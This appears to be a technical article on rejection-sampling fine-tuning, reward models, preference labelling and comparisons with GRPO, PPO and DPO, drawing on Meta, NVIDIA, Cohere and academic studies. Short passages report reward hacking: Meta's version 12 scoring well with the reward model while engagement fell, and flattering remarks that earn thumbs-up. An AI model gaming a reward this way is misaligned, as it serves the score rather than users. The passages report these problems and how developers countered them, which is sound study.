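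### A successor in Meta's chat apps

Other companies had adopted similar recipes by the time Llama 3.1 appeared. In 2024 the AI newsletter Interconnects cited NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, which went through four rounds of preference training, and Apple's foundation models. Apple drew candidate responses from many models and kept the best response for each prompt. Based partly on rumours, Interconnects estimated that Meta had spent at least $10–20 million on preference data for the final Llama 3.1 models.

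The closest documented successor to these pipelines trains a model for chatting with fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model that Meta built from Llama 3.1, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. Annotators ranked pairs of answers by how engaging they were and rewrote poor ones. A 70B reward model trained on the rankings then helped select fine-tuning data from new answers to prompts in recent user conversations.

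Meta chose a suitable model for each prompt and kept its best answer only if the score was above a threshold. The threshold could remove hard prompts, as the Llama 3 code filter did. The candidate answers came from both 70B and 405B models, although Meta deployed only the 70B models.

After supervised fine-tuning, each version went through a small amount of DPO for urgent fixes and then reinforcement learning. Meta tested new versions on randomly chosen users for a week at a time. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, a measure of how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, a measure of how much they used them. Engagement was Meta's goal, but higher engagement doesn't mean that users were better off. The tests also didn't separate the effect of rejection sampling from the effects of other changes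 between versions.

The same experiments give direct evidence that reward models become outdated. Nie and colleagues tested a reward model trained on data up to November 2024 on comparisons from live conversations in the December batch. It picked the response annotators preferred 54.6% of the time, not much better than guessing. A reward model whose training data included the December batch reached 66.9%. This supports Meta's earlier decision to collect comparisons throughout the training of Llama 2.

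Version 12 was the exception among the eight. It was trained with aggressive reinforcement learning, and the reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, but in only 43.7% on internal ones. Depth of engagement fell by 2.9%, and breadth hardly changed. Meta then aimed to keep the reward model's win rate below 65% in each round, and treated a large gap between the win rates on the two sets of conversations as a warning.

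Meta also trained models to predict whether users would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. It considered these predictions too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. For example, people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where polite or flattering remarks are common. After version 12, Meta used the predictions only as extra scores when ranking candidate answers for fine-tuning. Choosing among a few sampled answers exploits a score's flaws less than training a model directly to maximize that score.

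### Who uses reward-model selection now

*Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its model for businesses, describes a sequence much like Meta's. In the final "polishing" phase, Cohere ranked answers for supervised fine-tuning with a reward model trained on human preferences. It then alternated between online reinforcement learning and training on fixed preference data, which it found reduced reward hacking.

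For the chat data in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA sampled several answers to each prompt from GLM-5, another developer's model, and used a generative reward model to pick the best one. This type of reward model writes out an assessment of the answers before scoring them. The selection step is the same as in Llama 3.

NVIDIA sometimes left weaker answers in the earlier turns of a conversation to teach the model to recover from them. It trained the model only on the final, selected answer, so the model could learn this without also learning to write weak answers.

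Human rankings enter these pipelines through the reward model's training data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model that NVIDIA trained on its HelpSteer3 data, votes from the public comparison site Arena, and synthetic safety examples. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same mixture. Both times, NVIDIA used the resulting model to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. The same human judgements can therefore serve several generations of models, which saves money, but each new policy's answers are less like the ones people compared.

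Outside chat, NVIDIA selected answers mostly by checking them. For programs that run on its graphics chips, it sampled several versions, rejected those that didn't compile or gave wrong numbers, and kept the fastest of the rest. This is best-of-n selection using measured speed instead of a reward model's score. For mathematics, NVIDIA used an LLM judge to filter solutions by comparing each with a reference answer, which left about 545,000 solutions to 95,000 problems.

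Some checks were much weaker. For one set of contest programming problems, NVIDIA sampled ten solutions per problem and removed those that failed to compile, but a program can compile and still give the wrong answer.

Tencent combined three checks for *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model that interprets images for robots and other physical agents. It first used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, then sampled four solutions to each question. It accepted a solution only if the final answer passed a check and an LLM judge approved the reasoning. It also favoured questions on which the accepted solutions agreed, since agreement makes a lucky guess less likely. But agreement is also more common on easy questions, so this preference may have tilted the data towards what the model could already do.

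The result was about a million examples. Tencent used them to train a fresh copy of the pre-trained model instead of further training the model that had produced them, because reinforcement learning had narrowed that model's range of answers. A second stage of reinforcement learning followed. The report credits this pattern to work by the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. Here, rejection-sampling fine-tuning complements reinforcement learning by transferring what one stage has taught to a model with a broader range of answers.

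Some developers use a reward model without using it to select fine-tuning data. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trains its policy by reinforcement learning against an open reward model from Skywork, with no new human annotation. The prompts for this stage come from HH-RLHF, the dataset that Anthropic collected in 2022. Any human judgement behind the scores comes from Skywork's training data. Others can therefore copy the recipe without paying for new annotation, but nobody has compared the new policy's own answers to keep the reward model current.

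### What developers don't publish

These reports show that the method is still in use, but not how common it is. Most developers who describe their training in detail also release their models' weights, and they may train their models differently from other developers. Even they leave out a lot; the Llama 3 paper, for example, breaks its preference data down by percentage without giving a total, although the Llama 2 paper gives the exact number of comparisons.

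Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developer has released all of its human preference data and the methods for collecting it. Many teams avoid collecting their own data, partly because of the cost, and use existing reward models or judgements from AI models instead. He puts a small contract at about $500,000, and the first batches often contain a lot of unusable data.

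The balance between human and AI judgements isn't public for the latest models either, so outsiders can't tell how much a closed laboratory's reward model reflects people's choices rather than another model's. Some products also collect preferences from their users, as when ChatGPT shows two answers and asks which is better. Lambert notes that companies may train future models on these choices or use them only to compare versions.

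## Which judgements should go to people and which to models?

Human labels are most valuable on comparisons that a model would get wrong and that people can judge reliably. The gap between a reward model's scores for two answers is only a rough guide to which comparisons these are. The gap may be small because the answers are about equally good, or because the training data contained nothing like them. A large gap may also favour the worse answer.

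### Clear differences and near ties

When Meta tested its Llama 2 reward models on new comparisons, accuracy fell steadily as the annotators' preferences got weaker. The table shows how often each model picked the same answer as the annotator.

| Annotator's preference | Helpfulness model, helpfulness test | Safety model, safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
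| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Meta's annotators also agreed with each other less on close pairs than on clear ones, so the model's low accuracy on close pairs isn't enough reason to give those pairs to people and the clear ones to models. If 55% of people prefer answer A, even a perfect model can match a single annotator's choice only 55% of the time. The 54.7% could therefore be close to the highest achievable accuracy or well below it, and we can't tell which from this test.

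Near ties also take many more annotators to settle. If people split 73–27, a majority vote among 11 annotators picks the more popular answer 95% of the time. Reaching the same reliability on a 55–45 split takes about 270 annotators. The developer gains little from the extra work, since almost as many people prefer the other answer.

Some pairs only look like ties. Two answers about a drug dose may seem equally good to a crowdworker, while a pharmacist can see that one is dangerous. These pairs are worth sending to people, but only to those with relevant expertise. For the HelpSteer3 preference data, Wang and colleagues required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. If a pair's average grade was a tie, they excluded it from reward-model training.

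### What reward-model benchmarks measure

Most reward-model benchmarks avoid split opinion by using answers known to be right or wrong. The best models now score above 95% on RewardBench (2024), the first widely used benchmark, so it no longer separates them. Wang and colleagues point out that formatting reveals some of the answers. In the mathematics section, correct solutions put the result in a box, while wrong ones put it after a heading. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training.

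*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six parts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The table compares Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an LLM judge, with the top reward model in the paper's results, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2.

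| Skill tested | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Checking precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Complying or refusing appropriately | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Spotting off-topic answers | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Treating equally correct answers alike | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The small reward model did better overall, but the judge was clearly better at mathematics. Both were weakest on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A short program can check these, so they needn't go to people or a reward model. In the factual part, two LLMs decided which answers were accurate, with only spot checks by people, so an error that both LLMs made would count as correct.

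The benchmark predicts best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and its average result was 0.87, so the scores account for about three quarters of the variation in results. *RM-Bench* (2024), an earlier benchmark, found a similar pattern for code and mathematics.

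However, six of the seven tests have answers that a program can check, and the reward models ranged from weak to strong, so the score may be a poorer guide for choosing between two good reward models for ordinary conversation. Malik and colleagues didn't fine-tune a policy on the winning answers, but they did use 17 reward models for PPO. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Those built from a different starting model than the policy produced worse ones, even when their benchmark scores were high.

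### What human labels add

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much human work contributed to its reward models. The team started with a model trained on a small filtered dataset and added more pairs. The average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points when only LLMs had checked the new pairs, and by 2.3 points when people had checked them.

The gain depended heavily on what the annotators had to work with:

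| What annotators could use | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| Also an LLM's notes on what a good answer to that prompt needs | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, LLM assistants and a detailed checking procedure | 3.2 |

The same annotators worked under all three conditions but judged a different set of pairs in each. Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may be noise. A quick human opinion may therefore add hardly more than an LLM's. People added much more when they looked up facts and had code run to check that it worked.

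Wang and colleagues encouraged their annotators to search the web but banned LLM tools. Liu and colleagues allowed LLMs as long as the annotator made the final decision. Their results suggest that such help improves labels, but it also makes the labels less useful as an independent check on LLMs.

Once they had reliable human labels, Liu and colleagues used models to extend them. Showing an LLM similar pairs that people had already labelled improved the resulting reward model by 0.9 points compared with using the LLM alone. For tens of millions of other pairs that already had labels, one of their filters kept the labels the reward model agreed with and sent only the disagreements to LLMs. This saves a lot of work, but a wrong label goes through if the reward model makes the same mistake.

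### RLTHF: people label where two models disagree

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a way to find the pairs that most need human labels. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, but the method produces preference data that a developer can use in other ways too. It works as follows:

1. An LLM reads the developer's criteria and picks the better answer in every pair.
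2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels.
3. For each pair, the developer subtracts the score of the answer the LLM rejected from the score of the one it chose, then sorts the pairs by this gap.
4. Pairs at the top keep their labels, because the reward model strongly agrees with the LLM.
5. The developer flips the labels at the extreme bottom, where the reward model strongly favours the answer the LLM rejected.
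6. People label pairs in a band just above those.
7. The developer trains a new reward model on the trusted and human-labelled pairs, along with some from the middle, and returns to step 3.

The reward model's scores can contradict labels it was trained on because it learns the patterns most of them share. If the LLM usually chooses accurate summaries but chooses an inaccurate one by mistake, the reward model will probably still score the accurate one higher, which gives that pair a negative gap.

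The sorted gaps form a curve that is steep at both ends and flatter in the middle. The trusted region ends where the curve first flattens out. If this happens at a gap of +2, the algorithm flips the labels of pairs below −2, and people label from −2 upwards.

Each human label counts four times in training so that the far more numerous LLM labels don't outweigh it. The algorithm also leaves out many of the doubtful middle pairs at first and adds more of them in later cycles. Without these two measures, five cycles raised accuracy on one dataset only from 75.0% to 75.8%, whereas it reached 87.7% with them.

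Xu and colleagues tested RLTHF on Anthropic's 161,000 comparisons of assistant answers (HH-RLHF) and OpenAI's 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries (TL;DR). They ran the cycle on a random quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the rest. People labelled 6% of the full HH-RLHF dataset and 7% of TL;DR, or about a quarter of the pairs in each sample.

With this labelling effort, accuracy on new pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR. Policies trained with DPO on the resulting labels did slightly better than policies trained on all the human labels. On HH-RLHF, an LLM judge preferred responses from the first group to those of a supervised fine-tuned model 58.1% of the time, against 55.7% for policies trained on the fully human-labelled data and 52.5% when the same number of human labels went to random pairs.

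The "human" labels in these experiments, though, came from existing public datasets, and Xu and colleagues had first changed many of them. They trained a reward model on the original labels and flipped every label that contradicted its predictions, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They did this because the datasets contain many annotation errors, and DPO did work better with the flipped labels. But some of the flips probably replaced real minority preferences with the reward model's predictions.

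The reported accuracy therefore measures agreement with labels that another reward model had already made more consistent. A model that matches 89.6% of the flipped HH-RLHF labels would match only about 70% of the originals if its errors were unrelated to the flips. The experiment also assumed that annotators give clean labels on the hardest pairs, where real annotators probably agree least. RLTHF may still save a lot of work, but the 6–7% figure comes from a simulation, and a real project might need several people to label each difficult pair.

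### Errors that the models share

RLTHF is weakest where the LLM and the reward model confidently make the same mistake. Suppose the LLM consistently prefers explanations that wrongly attribute the Moon's phases to the Earth's shadow, because they are short and easy for a child to follow. The reward model learns this preference from the LLM's labels and gives those answers much higher scores. The pairs then fall in the trusted region, where people don't label them, and go into the next reward model's training data.

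As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues have people check a sample from the trusted region, less than 0.1% of the data, before relying on that region. This would reveal a serious misunderstanding of the task but could miss a rarer error. If an error affected 1% of the trusted pairs, even a sample of 160 pairs, about 0.1% of HH-RLHF, would miss it one time in five. If the sample did include one such pair, the people checking it might take the error for an isolated slip.

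Using a second LLM as a check helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on multiple-choice questions and found that they often gave the same wrong answer. More accurate models tended to agree more often when they were wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

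Voting among models doesn't solve this either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The questions were factual, so shared errors may be more or less common when models compare open-ended answers. Developers still have good reason to have people check some of the pairs on which all the models agree.

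### Choosing which pairs to label

Active learning methods choose which examples to label next based on what a model has learned so far. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) develops one for preference pairs. The method estimates the gap between the two answers' true scores, along with a confidence interval. More labels could help if the interval includes zero. If the whole interval lies on one side of zero, the better answer is already clear, however wide the interval is.

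Their simpler algorithm picks the pair with the largest value of

half the width of the interval − |estimated gap|

Suppose there are three pairs to choose from:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Interval | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 0.5 to 4.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | −1.0 to 2.0 | 1.0 |

A method that selects for the greatest uncertainty would pick A, and one that selects for the smallest gap would pick B. Zhao and Jun's algorithm picks C, where the better answer is unclear and the model still has a lot to learn.

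They show the advantage with d unrelated pairs, where all but one have a true gap of 1 and the last has a small gap ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a standard method that only tries to reduce uncertainty needs about d/ε² labels to get every pair right, while theirs needs about d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200. But half of the 200 go to the single near tie, because the goal is to get every pair right regardless of how much each one matters. A developer could avoid this by capping the number of labels per pair.

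On HH-RLHF, the algorithm trained more accurate reward models than five alternatives, including random selection. Zhao and Jun then used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. The results favoured their method over all five alternatives, though some differences were within the margin of error. Two other reward models judged the chosen answers, so the test doesn't show that people would prefer them. The experiment used the dataset's existing labels and trained only the final scoring layer on top of a frozen language model, so it isn't clear how much the method would save in a full-scale project.

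### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

The extra labels can also come from an LLM. In their NeurIPS paper *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a reward model that reads both answers together. It estimates how much better one is than the other, and how far the pair is from anything in the training data. If that distance is above a threshold, an LLM judge that reasons before it decides compares the answers instead.

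This separates the two reasons for a small gap. A stronger judge has little to add when the pair is of a familiar kind and people are divided, but it may have information the reward model lacks when the pair is unfamiliar. Comparing the two answers directly also avoids the arbitrary offset in each prompt's scores, which would make the uncertainty of a single score hard to interpret.

The reward model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on 6,766 human comparisons. The judge was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025. The table shows the combined system's accuracy on RM-Bench, which includes pairs where style makes the worse answer look better.

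| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty worked better than choosing them at random, but most of the improvement came from using the judge at all. The uncertain pairs also took the judge longer, so the advantage is smaller at equal running time.

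Sending every pair to the judge raised accuracy from 59.5% to 95.7% in mathematics and from 54.2% to 87.8% in code, but only from 67.1% to 76.8% in chat and from 91.2% to 92.0% in safety. A stronger model is therefore a good replacement for human labels mainly where the hard part is working out which answer is correct.

Xu, Lu and colleagues then used the system for reinforcement learning. The policy scored 29.8 on Arena-Hard when the system sent 18.3% of pairs to the judge, 28.5 when a similar number of pairs were chosen at random, and 28.1 without the judge. In rejection sampling, a developer could use the judge less often, since only comparisons among the top few candidates are likely to change which one wins.

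They also suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people and adding their answers to the reward model's training data. This seems most useful for chat, where the judge was least accurate. Like RLTHF, however, the method doesn't send people the pairs on which the reward model is confident, even when it is wrong.

### Why human labels need renewing

A reward model needs new human labels because the policy stops producing the kind of answers that people compared. Early on, annotators may often choose between a correct explanation of the Moon's phases and one that describes an eclipse. A few rounds later, the policy rarely makes that mistake, and the choice is between two mostly correct explanations, one of which gets the lit side of the Moon wrong. The old labels do little to help the reward model choose between these.

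The policy may also start giving answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Xu, Lu and colleagues found higher uncertainty on pairs from new sources than on pairs from the training source, and accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. In a more direct example, from Meta's character chat models, a reward model whose data stopped one month earlier did little better than guessing on new live conversations.

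An old test set can hide the decline, because the reward model may still be accurate on old answers. For each new batch of Llama 2 comparisons, Meta set aside 1,000 as a test set. At an accuracy of about 63%, a test of this size has a margin of error of 3 percentage points, so it can detect a large fall in accuracy but not a small one.

The test pairs should be drawn at random from the current policy's answers. Pairs chosen because the reward model is uncertain about them are better for training, but they are harder than average, so testing on them underestimates the reward model's accuracy. A developer can therefore split each round's annotation budget between random pairs for measuring accuracy and pairs that are likely to improve the model.

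### Auditing the selected answers

Active selection, routing and RLTHF all use a model's estimates to decide which examples people judge. A random audit doesn't depend on those estimates, so it can find errors that models make with high confidence.

Suppose a reward model has selected answers to 100,000 prompts. The developer picks 200 of the answers at random, and people find that 10 were bad choices. The estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%, so the full dataset could contain about 3,000 to 9,000 bad choices. Checking 1,000 answers and finding 50 errors would narrow the interval to about 4% to 6.5%. If people found no errors in 200 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

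The overall error rate can be low even when the rate for one kind of prompt is high. If the 200 answers cover ten kinds equally, there are only 20 of each. One error in 20 is also a rate of 5%, but the interval runs from about 1% to 24%. Reading the errors is often more useful than counting them, because the policy could learn a false claim that is repeated in ten answers, while ten unrelated errors may do little harm.

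A developer can check more answers from a risky group, as long as the error estimate accounts for this. Suppose the reward model was confident about 90% of the selected answers. The developer checks 150 of these and finds 3 errors, then checks 50 of the others and finds 15. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the selected answers gives 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%, or 4.8%. Simply pooling the results gives 18 errors in 200, or 9%, which is too high because uncertain answers make up 25% of the checked answers but only 10% of the selected ones.

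The auditors need a clear definition of an error. A slight preference for another candidate shouldn't count, or the audit will mostly measure near ties. One option is to show them the reward model's choice and another candidate in random order, without saying which is which, and count an error only if they find the other candidate clearly better.

Auditors also make mistakes, which matter most when errors are rare. If auditors wrongly flag 3% of good choices and miss a fifth of the bad ones, an observed error rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of only 2.6%, and more than half of the flagged choices are false alarms. Having a second person review the flagged choices, mixed with some that weren't flagged, takes little extra work and removes many of the false alarms.

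## How does it compare with reinforcement learning and DPO?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning can all use the same scored answers. They differ mainly in whether the policy also learns from bad answers and how often it generates new answers during training. On problems with checkable solutions, training only on correct answers worked almost as well as reinforcement learning when the policy kept generating new answers, but much worse when it generated answers only once.

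### What each method learns from the same answers

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how well the policy will score, and favours answers that beat the prediction. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, does without a critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. The result is the answer's advantage:

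Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Training makes every token of an answer more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Both algorithms limit how far one batch of answers can change a token's probability, often to about 20%.

DPO works on preference pairs. Its loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

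where π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy, usually from before DPO began, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to that copy. This is the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss with a different score. An answer's score is now β times the rise in its log-probability since training began.

| | Source of answers | What the policy learns from | Models needed during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | A fixed policy, before training | Winners | Policy |
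| DPO | A fixed set of pairs | The gap between two answers | Policy and frozen copy |
| PPO | The current policy, throughout training | Answers above or below a predicted score | Policy, critic, reward model and usually a frozen copy |
| GRPO | The current policy, throughout training | Answers above or below their group's average | Policy, reward model or verifier, and sometimes a frozen copy |

Four answers to the Moon question have an average score of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 1.19. The next table shows how strongly each method pushes an answer's log-probability up or down at the start of training. DPO uses the best and worst answers as its pair, with β = 0.1. The numbers are comparable only within a column, because each method has its own learning rate.

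| Answer | Score | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp and ball | 2.0 | 1 | 1.31 | 0.05 |
| Runner-up | 1.0 | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Dull answer | 0.0 | 0 | −0.38 | 0 |
| Eclipse answer | −1.2 | 0 | −1.39 | −0.05 |

GRPO pushes hardest against the eclipse answer, which rejection-sampling fine-tuning doesn't use. DPO uses both the best and worst answers, but its push weakens as the gap between their log-probabilities widens, falling from 0.05 to 0.012 once the gap has grown by 20 nats.

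With a verifier, GRPO's weights depend on how hard the prompt is. If one answer in a group of four is correct, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If three are correct, each gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning usually gives every correct answer the same weight, so easy prompts, which yield more correct answers, can dominate the training data.

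The methods are still closely related. *RAFT*, the 2023 version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, amounts to a simple reinforcement learning algorithm with a reward of 1 for selected answers and 0 for the rest, as *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out. The match is close only while the answers come from the current policy, because old samples resemble the policy's output less as training continues.

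### A controlled comparison with GRPO

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, tested whether GRPO's better results come from its training method or from the prompts it learns from. GRPO ignores groups of responses that all receive the same score, so it learns mainly from prompts the policy sometimes solves. If this selection of prompts explains the better results, rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the same prompts should do about as well.

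The task was a synthetic counting exercise. One problem starts with the integers from 3 to 51, keeps the multiples of 8, squares them, reverses their digits and asks for the median (652). Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 easy prompts, on 100 prompts of mixed difficulty, or on a curated set of the 73 mixed prompts that the untrained model had solved in some but not all of eight attempts.

For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the untrained model answered each prompt 192 times, and Chaudhry trained on the distinct correct answers. GRPO training ran for 300 updates, each using eight new answers to each of eight prompts. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for rejection-sampling fine-tuning on each prompt set but only one, untuned, for GRPO, so poor tuning of the simpler method probably doesn't explain the results. The table shows average accuracy on 300 new problems over three training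 runs.

| Training prompts | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

The untrained model scored 67.3%, so one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning hardly changed its accuracy. On the curated prompts, GRPO's lead has a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 15.1 points. GRPO used more sampled answers there (19,200 against 14,016), but its lead was similar on the other two sets, where the numbers of sampled answers were equal.

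Most of GRPO's improvement came on hard problems. The untrained model solved 29% of them, the models trained with rejection-sampling fine-tuning solved 23–30%, and the GRPO models solved 41–58%. The training data may explain much of this gap, since only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers to the mixed prompts were for hard problems. Limiting the number of answers per prompt might have narrowed the gap, but Chaudhry didn't test this.

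GRPO made the model more reliable but did not measurably widen the range of problems it could solve. On 100 of the test problems, with 64 attempts at each, the untrained model solved 98% at least once and the GRPO models solved 96–97%.

Curating the prompts didn't help rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Accuracy was 2.7 points lower than with the full mixed set, but it could change by up to 2.3 points when the same model ran on a different machine. In hindsight, a large gain was unlikely. The dataset contains only correct answers, so removing prompts that the model never solves changes little.

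Sampling again from the improved policy helped. After three rounds on the curated prompts, accuracy reached 70.1%, which closes 3.2 points, or about 30%, of GRPO's 10.9-point lead. This estimate is rough because 3.2 points is close to the variation between machines and the three rounds included more training steps. The remaining 7.7 points could come from learning from wrong answers, resampling 300 times instead of three, the higher learning rate or the extra samples, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

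GRPO's answers were longer than those from rejection-sampling fine-tuning and hit the length limit more often, which counted as a failure. Even if all the answers that hit the limit were wrong for GRPO and right for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, GRPO would still lead by 6 to 8 points. On a harder test, 20–55% of GRPO's answers hit the limit, too many for a useful comparison.

This is the most direct comparison of the two methods, but it tests one small model on one synthetic task with an exact verifier. It doesn't show which method works better when a reward model judges open-ended answers.

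### Why earlier studies found a smaller gap

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that training only on correct answers came close to GRPO. They drew prompts from about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration, the current policy answered 1,024 prompts four times each and was then trained on its correct answers. They also tested RAFT++, which adds to this method PPO's limit on probability changes and a correction for how much the policy has changed since it produced the answers. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

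| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Correct answers only (RAFT) | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Repeated rounds of DPO brought the Qwen model to 48.8%, less than any of the other methods.

RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed as its answers became less varied, and GRPO overtook it. GRPO's use of wrong answers seems to help mainly by keeping the policy from narrowing to a few solutions too early. Allowing larger increases in token probabilities kept RAFT++'s answers more varied and improved its performance late in training.

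Some wrong answers are not useful. When Xiong and colleagues used a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, dropping prompts on which all four answers were wrong improved results the most. GRPO does this automatically. Dividing by the standard deviation, the other distinctive part of GRPO's formula, added little.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that GRPO, as developers usually apply it to language models, is close to repeated fine-tuning on filtered answers. Their version trains the model toward correct answers and away from wrong ones with equal weight, so it isn't evidence that training on correct answers alone is enough. They also trained on only correct answers and on only wrong ones. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics and on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target.

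| Training | School mathematics | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 78.2% | 71.4% |
| Correct and wrong answers | 76.4% | 65.9% |
| Correct answers only | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Wrong answers only | 76.0% | 0.0% |

Training on wrong answers as well as correct ones improved Countdown results a lot, but wrong answers alone weren't enough to train a model that almost never won at the start. The benefit also wasn't consistent. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, training on correct answers alone scored 44.0% on Countdown, compared with 37.7% for GRPO.

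Learning from wrong answers can also make a policy's answers longer. The original form of GRPO spreads an answer's advantage evenly over its tokens, so a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets a penalty of 0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.005 if it is 200. Samineni and colleagues found that wrong answers grew much longer under GRPO and under their own version, while training on correct answers alone kept lengths roughly steady.

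These results don't contradict Chaudhry's. The 2025 experiments sampled from the current policy in every iteration, and Xiong and colleagues had a very large supply of prompts. Chaudhry sampled once and trained for several passes on answers to at most 100 prompts. Stale samples and too few prompts could each have limited how well rejection-sampling fine-tuning worked, and none of the experiments isolated the effect of resampling more often. Meta's Llama pipelines fall in between, with many prompts but only five or six rounds.

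### Rejection sampling before DPO

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran et al., 2026) tested whether DPO makes rejection-sampling fine-tuning unnecessary. Its models predict the product of a chemical reaction, and a program checks for an exact match. The full training had three stages: training on explanations from a larger model, Kimi K3, then rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, then DPO on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The table shows accuracy on 5,000 new reactions, including for models that skipped rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

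| Training after the Kimi K3 explanations | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 79.0% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 38.9% | 79.3% |
| DPO | 37.1% | 78.8% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, then DPO | 42.8% | 79.6% |

Skipping rejection-sampling fine-tuning lowered the 8B model's score by 5.7 points and the 27B model's by 0.8. The larger model had much less room to improve, since 85.8% of its sampled answers to the training reactions were already correct after the first stage, compared with 16.6% for the smaller one. A developer can measure this rate before deciding whether another stage is worth running.

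Less training might explain the 8B model's loss without the middle stage. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning took 46 GPU-hours and DPO took 20, and the researchers didn't try spending the extra time on more DPO. A shortage of preference pairs doesn't explain the loss, because the model still had 26,661 pairs without the middle stage, compared with 28,747 with it. Aneesh and colleagues also trained each version only once, so the 0.8-point difference for the 27B model could easily be chance.

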